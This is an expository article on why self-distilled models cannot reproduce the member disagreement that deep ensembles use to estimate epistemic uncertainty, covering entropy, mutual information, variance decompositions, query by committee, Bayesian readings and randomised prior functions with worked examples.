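# Why a model trained on its own predictions cannot supply the disagreement that ensembles use to measure uncertainty

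## Ensembles, distillation and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of separately trained models, called members. Averaging the members' predictions usually gives a more accurate prediction than a single member does. Practitioners also compare the predictions, and widely take disagreement on an input as a sign that the models have not learned the right answer for it. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is either the same model as the student or one with the same design and training data.

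An ensemble of five models takes about five times the computation of one, both in training and at every prediction. A way to get the same measure of uncertainty with less computation would be useful, and a model's own predictions are about the easiest data to get. The claim at issue is that a model trained on its own predictions cannot supply the disagreement that ensembles use to measure uncertainty. Whether this is true depends on what the claim is taken to cover and which kind of uncertainty one wants to measure.

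### Probabilities and entropy

A classifier assigns inputs to a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier computes a score for every class, then applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to give probabilities that add up to 1. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat picture for which a model outputs 72% cat, 20% fox, 6% dog and 2% rabbit. A language model does the same at each step, with the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next as its classes. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a token, appending it and computing new probabilities.

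Entropy measures how spread out such a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The cat prediction comes to about 1.16 bits, out of a possible 2 for four classes. (Papers that use the natural logarithm report nats instead; the fair coin then has 0.69.)

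A prediction with low entropy can still be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two test photographs that an image classifier misclassified with probabilities of 83% and 88%. High entropy is also ambiguous, which matters more here.

### Two coins at 50%

Suppose a coin has been tossed thousands of times and landed heads in about half of them. The sensible forecast for the next toss is 50% heads. A second coin has never been tossed, and it may be bent or have the same face on both sides. With no reason to favour either face, the forecast is again 50%. Both forecasts have an entropy of 1 bit.

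The difference appears when the coins are tossed. Suppose each lands heads ten times in a row. The forecast for the familiar coin stays at or very near 50%, because the run was luck. For the new coin, a forecaster who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should now put the probability of heads on the next toss at 11/12, or about 92%.

The uncertainty about the familiar coin is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even for someone who knew exactly how the process generates its outcomes. Most of the uncertainty about the new coin is epistemic, which means it comes from not knowing the process. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same contrast by asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50%, as for a coin toss, but looking the word up in a dictionary would remove the uncertainty.

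Someone who has to act immediately on the 50% may not care where it came from, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. The source matters when they could instead decline to answer, wait, or collect more data. Collecting more data on the familiar coin, for example, would not reduce the uncertainty.

Defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, as textbooks often do, works for the new coin but not in general. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample that can be restated with coins. All the training data are tosses of a fair coin, but the question is about a second coin, which has the same face on both sides, and nobody knows which face. A million more tosses of the fair coin would leave the forecast for the second coin at 50%, while one toss of the second coin would settle it. The uncertainty comes entirely from ignorance,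 yet more of the original kind of data can't reduce it. Defining epistemic uncertainty in terms of knowing the process is therefore safer.

However, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when a learner is given one feature, so that some uncertainty looks irreducible, but separate cleanly when it is given a second. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. A trained model also has no access to the true process, so its figure for aleatoric uncertainty is an estimate that can be wrong.

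### How a deep ensemble is trained

A single ordinary classifier outputs 50% for the familiar coin and may well output 50% for the new one, in which case we can't tell the two apart from that number. The most common attempt to get the missing information is a deep ensemble, which is an ensemble of neural networks.

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks of the same design, five by default, each on the whole training set. The networks differed only in their random initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and in the order in which they processed the examples. Both depend on the seed, the number that starts the program's random number generator. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as networks with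 the same architecture and training data but different seeds. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of its members' probabilities.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the same data and found that random starting weights and shuffling produced enough variety. An older method, bagging, gives each member its own random resample of the training set, but it made their results worse. A resample of N examples drawn with replacement from N contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks do better with more data.

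They also trained each member with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest, on average, when the output equals the true probability. The usual loss for classifiers is one. Given enough tosses of a fair coin, this loss pushes every member towards 50%. Engineers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy. As far as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues knew, they were the first to study deep ensembles as a source of uncertainty estimates and to compare them with the approximate Bayesian methods of the time. The ensembles matched or beat those methods. A decade later, Gillis and Trappenberg surveyed the field and still treated deep ensembles as the gold standard.

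*JUCAL* (2026) compares two extreme cases that show how the members' predictions separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If every member outputs 50% heads, the predictions match, and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If half the members output nearly 100% heads and the other half nearly 100% tails, the average is still 50%, but the predictions conflict, and the uncertainty counts as epistemic. Disagreement is how much the members' predictions for the same input differ, and researchers usually compute it as a mutual information or a variance.

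Disagreement measures an ensemble's ignorance only if its members disagree on inputs the training data doesn't cover, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that they will. Given a coin absent from the training data, five networks might give different predictions, or might all output 50%, or might all output 90% heads for the same bad reason. The networks have the same design and learned from the same examples, so their predictions are not independent.

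### Distillation

The compute needed to run an ensemble was also the original motive for distillation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted one small model with the accuracy of a large model or a whole ensemble. Their method trains a student to match a teacher on a collection of inputs called the transfer set. The transfer set can be the original training data, or it can be unlabeled inputs, since the teacher provides the targets.

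In the basic version these are soft targets, which are the teacher's full list of probabilities for each input. An ordinary label for the cat picture is just "cat". The soft target also shows that the picture looks rather like a fox and hardly at all like a rabbit. Because a good teacher often puts nearly all the probability on one class, Hinton and colleagues divided the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax, which flattens the probabilities and gives the small ones more influence on training. They trained the student at the same high temperature and set it back to 1 afterwards. Where true labels were available, they added a second, lightly weighted loss term for predicting them.

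One speech recognition test used ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights. A single network correctly classified 58.9% of the short frames of sound, and averaging the predictions of all ten raised this to 61.1%. One student network trained on those averages reached 60.8%, keeping almost all of the gain. Because its targets were averages, the student received no information about how far the ten networks had differed on any given frame.

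In another experiment, they removed every handwritten 3 from the transfer set, so the student never saw one. After they corrected one number, the student's built-in bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned to do this from the soft targets, in which the teacher gave small probabilities to "3" on pictures of other digits. A student can therefore copy its teacher's behaviour on inputs well outside the transfer set.

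A language model can produce so many possible texts that nobody can write out a teacher's probability for each. Engineers therefore often let the teacher generate a text and train the student on this sampled target as if it were a reference answer, as Fang and colleagues describe. For a fair coin, the soft target is "50% heads", while a sampled target is either "heads" or "tails". One sample gives little information about the teacher's probabilities, but the frequencies over many samples approach them, so a student fitted to enough samples ends up near the same 50%.

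### Self-distillation

Distillation can reduce errors even when the student is no smaller than its teacher. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) took a trained image classifier and trained a new network of identical design, starting from a different seed, on both the true labels and the first network's outputs. The students made fewer errors than their teachers. The procedure can be repeated for several generations, with each student teaching the next, but the gains shrink. Furlanello and colleagues also averaged the generations into an ensemble to cut the error rate further, but they did not use the differences between generations to measure uncertainty.

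With language models, "self-distillation" has come to mean something slightly different. As *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) defines it, one model is both teacher and student, and the teacher's only advantage is a richer prompt, such as one that includes the solution. The student starts with the teacher's weights rather than a new random initialization. *CRISP* (2026) uses this method to shorten reasoning. The teacher is the model with an added instruction to be concise, and the student learns to match it without the instruction. On Qwen3-14B, an open model, this cut the length of the reasoning by up to 56% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and raised accuracy by about three points. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) also aims to shorten outputs. Its teacher can read a chain of reasoning that is partly or wholly hidden from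 the student, so the student has to learn to do without writing it down.

The simplest version also drops the richer prompt. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then trained it on those solutions without checking whether any were correct. Qwen3-30B-Instruct then solved 55.3% of test problems on the first attempt, up from 42.4%. When generating the solutions, they had changed the sampling temperature and cut off unlikely tokens, so the training texts did not follow the model's normal probabilities.

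Self-distillation was meant to improve accuracy or shorten output, not to measure uncertainty. The problem arises when someone uses a self-distilled model, or a group of them, in place of an ensemble.

### Four readings of the claim

The statement that a model trained on its own predictions cannot supply an ensemble's disagreement can refer to at least four arrangements:

- One student alone. An engineer trains a student on a teacher's predictions and keeps only the student, which outputs one set of probabilities per input.
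- Exact copies. The engineer loads identical weights several times and treats the copies as members.
- Several random outputs of one model. A language model that receives the same question ten times can produce ten different answers, because it draws its tokens at random. This looks a good deal like ten members disagreeing.
- Several students of one teacher, each trained from a different seed. Their weights differ, and their predictions can differ too.

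*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) distinguishes variation within one student's outputs from variation between students, and reports that standard distillation suppresses the first but leaves plenty of the second. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers an ensemble made by adding a little noise to one model, and warns that such near-copies may hardly disagree even when the model is wrong. It proposes comparing models from different vendors instead.

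Whether the claim is true depends on which of the four readings is meant. For exact copies, it is true without qualification. It is also true for a single ordinary student, but not for one deliberately trained to store the spread of a real ensemble. Repeated outputs of one model vary, but that variation is not by itself the quantity an ensemble measures. For several students with different seeds, the claim is false as stated because they do disagree, though it is still disputed how much their disagreement has to do with anything the teacher failed to learn.

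## What ensemble disagreement measures

Ensemble members that agree can have the same average prediction as members that conflict, so measuring disagreement requires their separate predictions as well as the average. The usual measure is a difference between two entropies for classifiers and a variance for models that predict a number.

### The entropy formula

Let p₁, p₂, …, p_M be the predictions of M members for one input, each a full list of class probabilities, and let p̄ be their plain average. The disagreement is

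I = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + H(p₂) + … + H(p_M)] / M,

which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, call the entropy of the average the total uncertainty. They treat the average entropy of the members as an estimate of the aleatoric part, and the difference as the epistemic part.

The table applies the formula to four inputs of a two-member ensemble. The outcome is heads or tails, the predictions are probabilities of heads, and the last three columns are in bits.

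| Input | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same for inputs A and B, and its entropy is 1 bit. On A each member's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so subtracting leaves a disagreement of zero. On B each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, which leaves a disagreement of 0.71 bits. On C the members differ moderately around 50%, and the formula gives only a small disagreement. On D the disagreement is zero because the members all predict 95%, and it would be zero even if 95% were far from the true probability.

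The result is zero when all members make the same prediction and positive otherwise, because averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than they are on average. For M members, the result cannot exceed log₂ M bits, which is 1 bit for two members and about 2.3 for five.

The difference is also the mutual information between the outcome and the index of the member, meaning the number of bits that learning one saves, on average, in predicting the other. Suppose we pick a member at random and draw heads or tails from its prediction. The outcome has the entropy of the average prediction if we don't know which member we picked, and only that member's own entropy if we do. Knowing the member saves an average of 0.71 bits on B and none on A.

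Mutual information is symmetric, so the outcome gives as many bits about the member as the member gives about the outcome. Suppose the two members are equally credible theories of one coin, and the coin lands heads. On B, Bayes' rule raises the probability of member 1 from 50% to 95%, and the entropy of the choice between the members falls from 1 bit to 0.29. On A, both members gave heads a 50% probability, so the toss leaves them equally probable. Disagreement is high where an observation would help to choose between the members, just as the forecaster learned something from tossing the new coin but not the familiar one.

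### Variance

A network that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, usually outputs a single value. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each network output a mean μ and a variance σ², with σ² as the network's estimate of the noise around its mean. The variance of the ensemble's combined prediction then splits in two, by a rule that statisticians call the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the members' σ² + variance of the members' μ.

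Disagreement is the variance of the members' means. If two members forecast 10°C and 20°C, each with a variance of 4, the average forecast is 15°C and the total variance is 4 + 25 = 29. Two members that both forecast 15°C, each with a variance of 29, give the same average and total variance, but their disagreement is 0 instead of 25.

At the time, it was common to train ordinary one-output networks and use the variance of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this on 20 noisy points scattered around the curve y = x³, and it did worse than having each network also learn to predict a variance. The variance between the networks' predictions leaves out the noise in the data, so at best it measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

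The law of total variance also applies to classes. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a prediction that gives heads probability p has variance p(1 − p). On input B, the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.0475 within the members and 0.2025 between them, while on input A all 0.25 is within the members.

Variance and mutual information, the entropy-based measure, do not always rank inputs the same way. Members that output 60% and 40% have higher variance than members that output 10% and 0% (0.01 against 0.0025) but lower mutual information (0.03 bits against 0.05), because entropy is sensitive to the difference between "unlikely" and "impossible". *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces such conflicts to the choice of loss function. Logarithmic loss leads to mutual information and squared loss to variance, and neither measure is wrong.

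None of these formulas includes the true outcome, so anyone with the members' predictions can compute disagreement on unlabelled inputs, which is a large part of its appeal.

### From disagreement to ignorance

So far this is only arithmetic on predictions. Reading the result as a measure of what the models have not learned takes an argument, and the argument has three premises:

1. Every member is a plausible fit. It accounts for the training data about as well as the others do, so the data give no reason to prefer one of them.
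2. Where the data fix the answer, every plausible fit gives that answer, and the members agree.
3. Where the data leave the answer open, plausible fits give different answers, and the arbitrary choices made in training each member lead to different ones.

If these premises all hold, the members disagree exactly where the data left the answer open. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to infer from disagreement that the data left the answer open, because plausible fits could not conflict if the data had settled it. Inferring from agreement that the data settled the answer also requires premise 3, which is much harder to ensure, so that inference is less safe.

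The argument is clearest in an idealised setting that Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe, where outcomes contain no noise and the true rule is one of the candidates the learner considers. The version space is the set of candidate rules that classify every training example correctly. A new input has a definite answer only if all these rules agree on it. All the uncertainty in this setting is epistemic, and an ensemble containing the whole version space would satisfy the premises by definition.

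Even so, what counts as "fixed by the data" depends on which candidate rules the learner considers. In one of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's illustrations, a rule is a rectangle that classifies the points inside it as positive. If all rectangles must be upright, every rectangle consistent with the data contains a certain new point, so its class is settled. Once tilted rectangles are also allowed, some consistent ones exclude the point, so the same data leave its class uncertain. For neural networks, the candidates depend on the architecture and the training procedure, and nobody can list them.

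A real ensemble has only five or ten members from the version space, so it matters that they are drawn independently. Suppose that half of the plausible fits give heads on some input and half give tails. Five independent members would all agree by luck once in 16 times, and ten members once in 512, so unanimity would be good evidence that most plausible fits agree. If the members' choices are correlated, unanimity is much weaker evidence, and if they always match, it is no evidence at all. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) remark in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

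Ensemble members need to share their training data, because the data should be the only reason they agree. Separate seeds make the random choices in each training run independent, but they don't remove a bias in the architecture that pushes every run towards the same answer.

### Committees that choose their own questions

Long before deep ensembles used disagreement between models to measure uncertainty, researchers used it to choose training examples. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples someone should label, because labels are expensive and many examples are redundant. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed drawing a committee of models at random from the version space, finding an input that half of the committee classified as positive and half as negative, and asking for its label.

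An input's label removes the hypotheses in the version space that predicted it incorrectly. When an input divides the version space into equal halves, its label provides 1 bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can provide. Measuring the version space directly is usually impossible, but a committee's vote estimates how an input would divide it.

Seung and colleagues worked this out for the game of finding a hidden number between 0 and 1 by guessing and hearing "higher" or "lower". Random guesses increasingly fall outside the interval that could still contain the number, where the reply is already known, and the expected error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of guesses. Halving the interval each time gains 1 bit per guess, so the error shrinks exponentially. A large committee comes close to halving it. For a perceptron, a single-layer network, learning to imitate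 another perceptron, they calculated that the error shrinks exponentially even with a committee of two. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) then showed that a two-member committee's error falls exponentially if the information gained per query stays above some positive level.

These conditions are favourable because there is no noise, the true rule is among the candidates, and the members are drawn at random from all the candidates that fit. Nobody can check all three conditions for a large neural network.

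Krogh and Vedelsby carried the idea over to regression and related disagreement to error by an exact formula. Let the members output v₁, …, v_M for an input whose true value is f, and let v̄ be their average. Then

(v̄ − f)² = average of (v_m − f)² − average of (v_m − v̄)².

The identity follows from writing each v_m − f as (v_m − v̄) + (v̄ − f), then squaring and averaging. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. In words, the ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus their disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. If the true value is 10 and two members output 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The ensemble's output is 11, so the disagreement is 9 and the ensemble's squared error is 1.

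Since a squared error cannot be negative, the disagreement cannot exceed the members' average squared error. High disagreement therefore guarantees that the members' errors are large on average, and this does not depend on any of the three premises. Krogh and Vedelsby warn that low disagreement does not guarantee small errors. If both members output 14, the disagreement is 0 and the squared error is 16.

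In their test, five small networks learned a square wave. The networks' disagreement on each input followed the error closely, though not perfectly. They then used disagreement to choose the training examples, each time taking the input on which the networks disagreed most out of 800 random ones. The resulting ensembles made smaller errors than ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples, and their results varied less from run to run.

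Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree because the formula subtracts disagreement from the error. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, compute an equivalent for classifiers by adding up the variance of the members' probabilities over all classes, which gives 0.405 on input B. Under the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, the averaged prediction improves on the average member by exactly this amount, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The spread is therefore both a warning about the individual members and the source of the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

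In active learning, the entropy formula came from a different problem. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) wanted to pick the input whose label would most reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters. Computing this reduction directly requires finding the entropy of a distribution over very many parameters, and updating that distribution for every possible label of every candidate input. But the expected reduction is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can also be computed from entropies of the label alone, which are easy to calculate for a yes-or-no label.

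The result is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions under individual parameter settings. Houlsby and colleagues interpreted maximizing it as a search for inputs on which individual parameter settings give confident but conflicting predictions, and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. An older method used only the entropy of the averaged prediction. In classification, that can lead a learner to repeatedly request labels for inputs where the classes overlap and the labels are mostly noise. With the table's figures, the older method would give A and B equal priority.

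### Are the members of a deep ensemble Bayesian samples?

Houlsby and colleagues relied on a Bayesian posterior. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of a model's weights. They then use the data to update the prior to a posterior, which gives more probability to settings that explain the data well. Malinin and colleagues treat the members of an ensemble as random draws from the posterior.

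This reading makes the three premises more precise. A plausible fit is one with appreciable posterior probability, and independence means that the draws are independent. As Gillis and Trappenberg note, the posterior narrows as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty disappears. However, Bayes' rule alone does not guarantee that members will agree on familiar inputs and increasingly disagree on unfamiliar ones. Malinin and colleagues present this as the desired behaviour, which one hopes to get by choosing a suitable prior.

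The members of a deep ensemble are local peaks of the posterior, called modes, rather than random draws from it, as McAfee and Barnes explain. Engineers commonly add a penalty for large weights to the training loss, and minimising the penalised loss is the same as maximising the posterior under a bell-shaped prior. Each training run therefore climbs to a peak and stops there. The ensemble counts these peaks equally, and adding members never turns it into the full posterior, because no member comes from the slopes between the peaks.

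Researchers dispute whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian. One side regards averaging over several peaks of the posterior as a rough version of averaging over all of it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues instead presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks, with a different aim. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and averages over them because the data have not yet shown which. An ensemble combines models into a more powerful one, which may work better when none of the candidates is true. McAfee and Barnes cite several comparisons in which deep ensembles beat variational inference, a common method that approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. One reason may be that the posteriors of deep networks have many peaks, and an ensemble includes models from several of them.

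In the formula, a deep ensemble's disagreement is exactly the mutual information between the outcome and the member index. It approximates the information that a label would give about the network's true weights, but nobody has a general bound on the approximation error.

### Whether different seeds reach different functions

Premise 3 would fail for deep ensembles if every seed led to the same function. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) found, in Gillis and Trappenberg's summary, that training runs with different seeds reach distinct modes separated by barriers of high loss. A network with weights on such a barrier would fit the data badly, so the ensemble's members are separate solutions, not small variations on one.

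Networks with different weights can still make identical predictions. For example, swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but no predictions. An ensemble needs members that differ as functions, and McAfee and Barnes cite the same work for the finding that they do. Gillis and Trappenberg also report that methods which reach several modes consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates of those they survey. This is good evidence that different seeds produce real variety, but testing whether that variety appears where there are no data requires changing the data.

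McAfee and Barnes ran such a test on the El Niño cycle of warming and cooling in the tropical Pacific. They trained three ensembles of 100 networks each on simulated climate records, one on 1850 to 1949, one on 1850 to 2024 and one on 1850 to 2098. On held-out simulations of 1850 to 1949, disagreement fell and accuracy rose with each extension of the training data. Disagreement also increased under simulated future warming, where the forecasts got worse. The members' average entropy, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, became a less reliable guide there. Both results fit the argument. Because they come from one climate model and one network design, they show that this reading of disagreement can work, but not how often it does.

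### Deploying one member or the average

Even when disagreement tracks ignorance, whether it should count as epistemic uncertainty depends on how the ensemble will be used. Alamri and colleagues make this point with a quantity called subjective risk. The usual way to judge a model is to draw outcomes from the true process and score the model's probabilities on them. Subjective risk instead draws outcomes from the model's prediction and scores the true probabilities on them. It is large when a model gives weight to outcomes that almost never happen. Nobody can compute all of it in practice, because that requires the true probabilities, but its parts are informative.

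If the true probability of heads for input B is 95%, the subjective risk under logarithmic loss is 0.29 bits for member 1, which predicts 95%, and 4.11 bits for member 2, which predicts 5%. The average is 2.20 bits, which is also the subjective risk of the ensemble's averaged prediction of 50%. The two figures are equal for any members and any true probability.

An engineer who will deploy one member, picked at random, can split the 2.20 bits into three parts: 1.20 for the gap between the averaged prediction and the truth, 0.71 for the disagreement, and 0.29 for the members' average entropy. The disagreement is a separate, epistemic term because the engineer does not know which member will be used. An engineer who will deploy the average does not have this uncertainty, so the 2.20 bits split into 1.20 for the same gap and 1.00 for the entropy of the average. That entropy, which people conventionally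 call aleatoric, includes the 0.71 bits of disagreement.

Alamri and colleagues also show that disagreement enters with a minus sign, as a benefit, when one treats the training set as random and asks how the ensemble as a whole will perform. This matches Krogh and Vedelsby's reason for wanting their networks to disagree. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no formula is inherently epistemic, and that the label depends on what one treats as the predictor and which choices are still open.

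Averaging the members changes how their uncertainty is labelled more than it changes how much is unknown. On input B the members conflict just as much after an engineer decides to average them, and that decision is no more informative than a coin toss about which member is right. Only someone who still has the members can see the conflict. If the engineer keeps only the averaged prediction, the 1 bit of uncertainty on B is identical to the 1 bit on A, and the 0.71 bits of disagreement on B cannot be recovered from the average.

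## When disagreement between members reflects ignorance

Engineers train the same network from different seeds to get plausible fits that differ wherever the data leave the answer open. But a seed only picks one of the networks that the training procedure tends to produce, and these need not match the range of explanations that the data allow. Young argues in a June 2026 preprint that disagreement therefore depends on the training procedure rather than on the ignorance it is meant to measure. Two theorems support this. In the first, disagreement vanishes although the ignorance remains, and in the second, the amount of disagreement depends on how the engineer sets the initial weights.

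### Networks that all learn to say 50%

The theorem about vanishing disagreement uses a variant of the earlier example, in which tosses of a fair coin reveal nothing about a second coin. The second coin now lands on its unknown favoured face only 90% of the time. The best forecast for it is still 50% heads, with an entropy of 0.693 nats (1 bit). Someone who knew which face it favours would still have 0.325 nats of uncertainty, so the other 0.368 nats are epistemic.

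An ensemble that represented this ignorance correctly would have half its members predict 90% heads and the other half 10%. The entropy formula would then give 0.368 nats of disagreement. Young tested this by training ensembles of eight small networks on a long series of such coin pairs, with a new pair for every training example. Each network received 12 tosses of the first coin and predicted a toss of the second. Across many pairs the second coin lands heads half the time, and nothing in the input helps to predict it, so an output of 50% gives the lowest loss, and all the networks learned to give it. Disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after 10 training steps, when it still came from the random initial weights. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the correct 0.368.

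The general theorem needs three assumptions. A single prediction rule must minimise the expected loss, and the networks must be able to represent it. With enough training, nearly every seed must lead to that rule. The measure of disagreement must change continuously with the predictions and equal zero when they match. Since all members then approach the same rule, their disagreement approaches zero. The epistemic uncertainty is a property of the coins, so training doesn't change it.

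In this example, the trained networks' 50% is the best available forecast, and events forecast at 50% do happen half the time. But the formula assigns all of their uncertainty to the members' average entropy, which people interpret as aleatoric uncertainty.

The collapse theorem applies to predictors trained across many datasets, such as networks that learn to draw conclusions from examples in their input. In this training, the second coin's tosses appear as targets, which pushes every member to 50%. A standard deep ensemble trains on one dataset. If that dataset contains only tosses of the first coin, the loss doesn't directly constrain predictions for the second, so members can differ there. The theorem is therefore not evidence against an ensemble of image classifiers trained on the same photographs.

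Showing that uncertainty estimates shrink as the training set grows is a common but questionable way to validate them, because how fast the true epistemic uncertainty shrinks depends on which data one adds. In the coin example, Young proves that k tosses of the second coin reduce this uncertainty to at most 0.6ᵏ nats, or under 0.08 after five tosses. If only one training toss in a thousand comes from the second coin, the learner needs on the order of a thousand tosses before the uncertainty falls much.

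More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two fair coins lie under separate cups, and we want to predict the second. Knowing the first would not help. If someone then tells us that the coins match, knowing the first would tell us the second, so the epistemic term rises from 0 to 1 bit. Young found a small effect like this in a model of random curves, where the term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of familiar examples grew from 2 to 32. A significant fall in the term, however, shows that the familiar data are relevant to the question. A statistical test based on this was correct in all 20 trials, but it requires a reliable estimate of the epistemic term, which Young could compute exactly in these trials.

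### What gradient descent leaves unchanged

A linear model with more weights than training examples is closer to a deep ensemble, because many settings of its weights fit the data perfectly. Its prediction for an input x is the weighted sum x·w. Let the rows of a matrix X be the training inputs, which we assume are linearly independent, and let y be the list of noise-free targets. Gradient descent minimises ½‖Xw − y‖², starting from random weights w₀. We derive the members' variance at a new input q in five steps.

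1. The gradient is Xᵀ(Xw − y). This is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the current error on it, so every step changes the weights by a combination of training inputs.
2. Split w₀ into a part that is a combination of training inputs and a remainder perpendicular to all of them. Let P be the matrix that keeps only the remainder. Training never changes Pw₀.
3. Training does change the other part, until the model fits every example. Only one combination of training inputs achieves this, namely v = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so every member reaches the same v.
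4. The trained weights are v + Pw₀, and the prediction at q is q·v + q·Pw₀.
5. The members share the term q·v. The other term equals (Pq)·w₀, since it makes no difference which of the two vectors we project. If the initial weights are independent with variance α², the variance of this term is α²‖Pq‖².

The disagreement is thus the variance of the initial weights times the squared length of the component of the query orthogonal to the training inputs. The derivation does not depend on where the targets y come from, so the result would also hold if they were a teacher's predictions.

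For example, suppose each member has two weights and is trained on one example, with input (1, 0) and target 2. Training moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at its initial value w₂. At the query (3, 0), every member predicts 6. At (3, 4), a member predicts 6 + 4w₂, so the variance across members is 16α², where α² is the variance of the initial weights.

The correct uncertainty at (3, 4) depends on the prior over the weights. If the prior gives each weight a variance of τ², the training example determines the first weight and leaves the second with variance τ². The true epistemic variance is then 16τ², and in general it is τ²‖Pq‖². The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Engineers choose α to make training work well, not to express a belief about the weights, so this factor could be large or small.

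Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, varying α over a roughly 300-fold range. The measured variances differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%. They matched the true epistemic variance only where α equaled τ.

Young concludes from this that disagreement is only initialization noise passed on to the predictions. That is a fair account of its size, but the formula also supports part of the usual reading, because disagreement is zero where the data determine the answer and positive where they don't. If every weight has the same prior variance, the factor (α/τ)² is the same at every query, so an ensemble with the wrong α still ranks the queries correctly by uncertainty. That ranking is enough to choose which example to label next, but not to decide whether a prediction is safe to act on. The ranking fails when the prior variance differs between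 weights. For example, if we knew beforehand that the second weight was close to zero, there would be little real uncertainty at (3, 4), but the members would still disagree there.

### Drawing the members from a prior

An engineer who draws the initial weights from the prior makes α equal to τ, and the members of this noise-free linear ensemble become exact samples from the posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a recipe that also works with noisy data. Each member gets its own draw θ̃ from the prior, and its own copy of the training targets with fresh noise added. The member's weights θ then minimise

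sum of (noisy target − prediction)² + (σ²/λ) ‖θ − θ̃‖²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and λ that of the prior. The penalty anchors each member to its own draw.

A case with one weight shows why this works. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement of the weight, with noise variance 1, gives 2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior has mean 1 and variance ½. The recipe puts each member halfway between its noisy target and its prior draw. The noisy target has mean 2 and variance 1, and the prior draw has mean 0 and variance 1, so the halfway point has mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½. Repeating the procedure therefore produces samples from the posterior without computing it.

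For neural networks, Osband and colleagues preferred a variant in which each member is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights, called a randomised prior function. Training fits the sum to the data. On inputs similar to the training data, the trainable network compensates for the fixed one and the members agree. On other inputs, the fixed networks still make their predictions differ.

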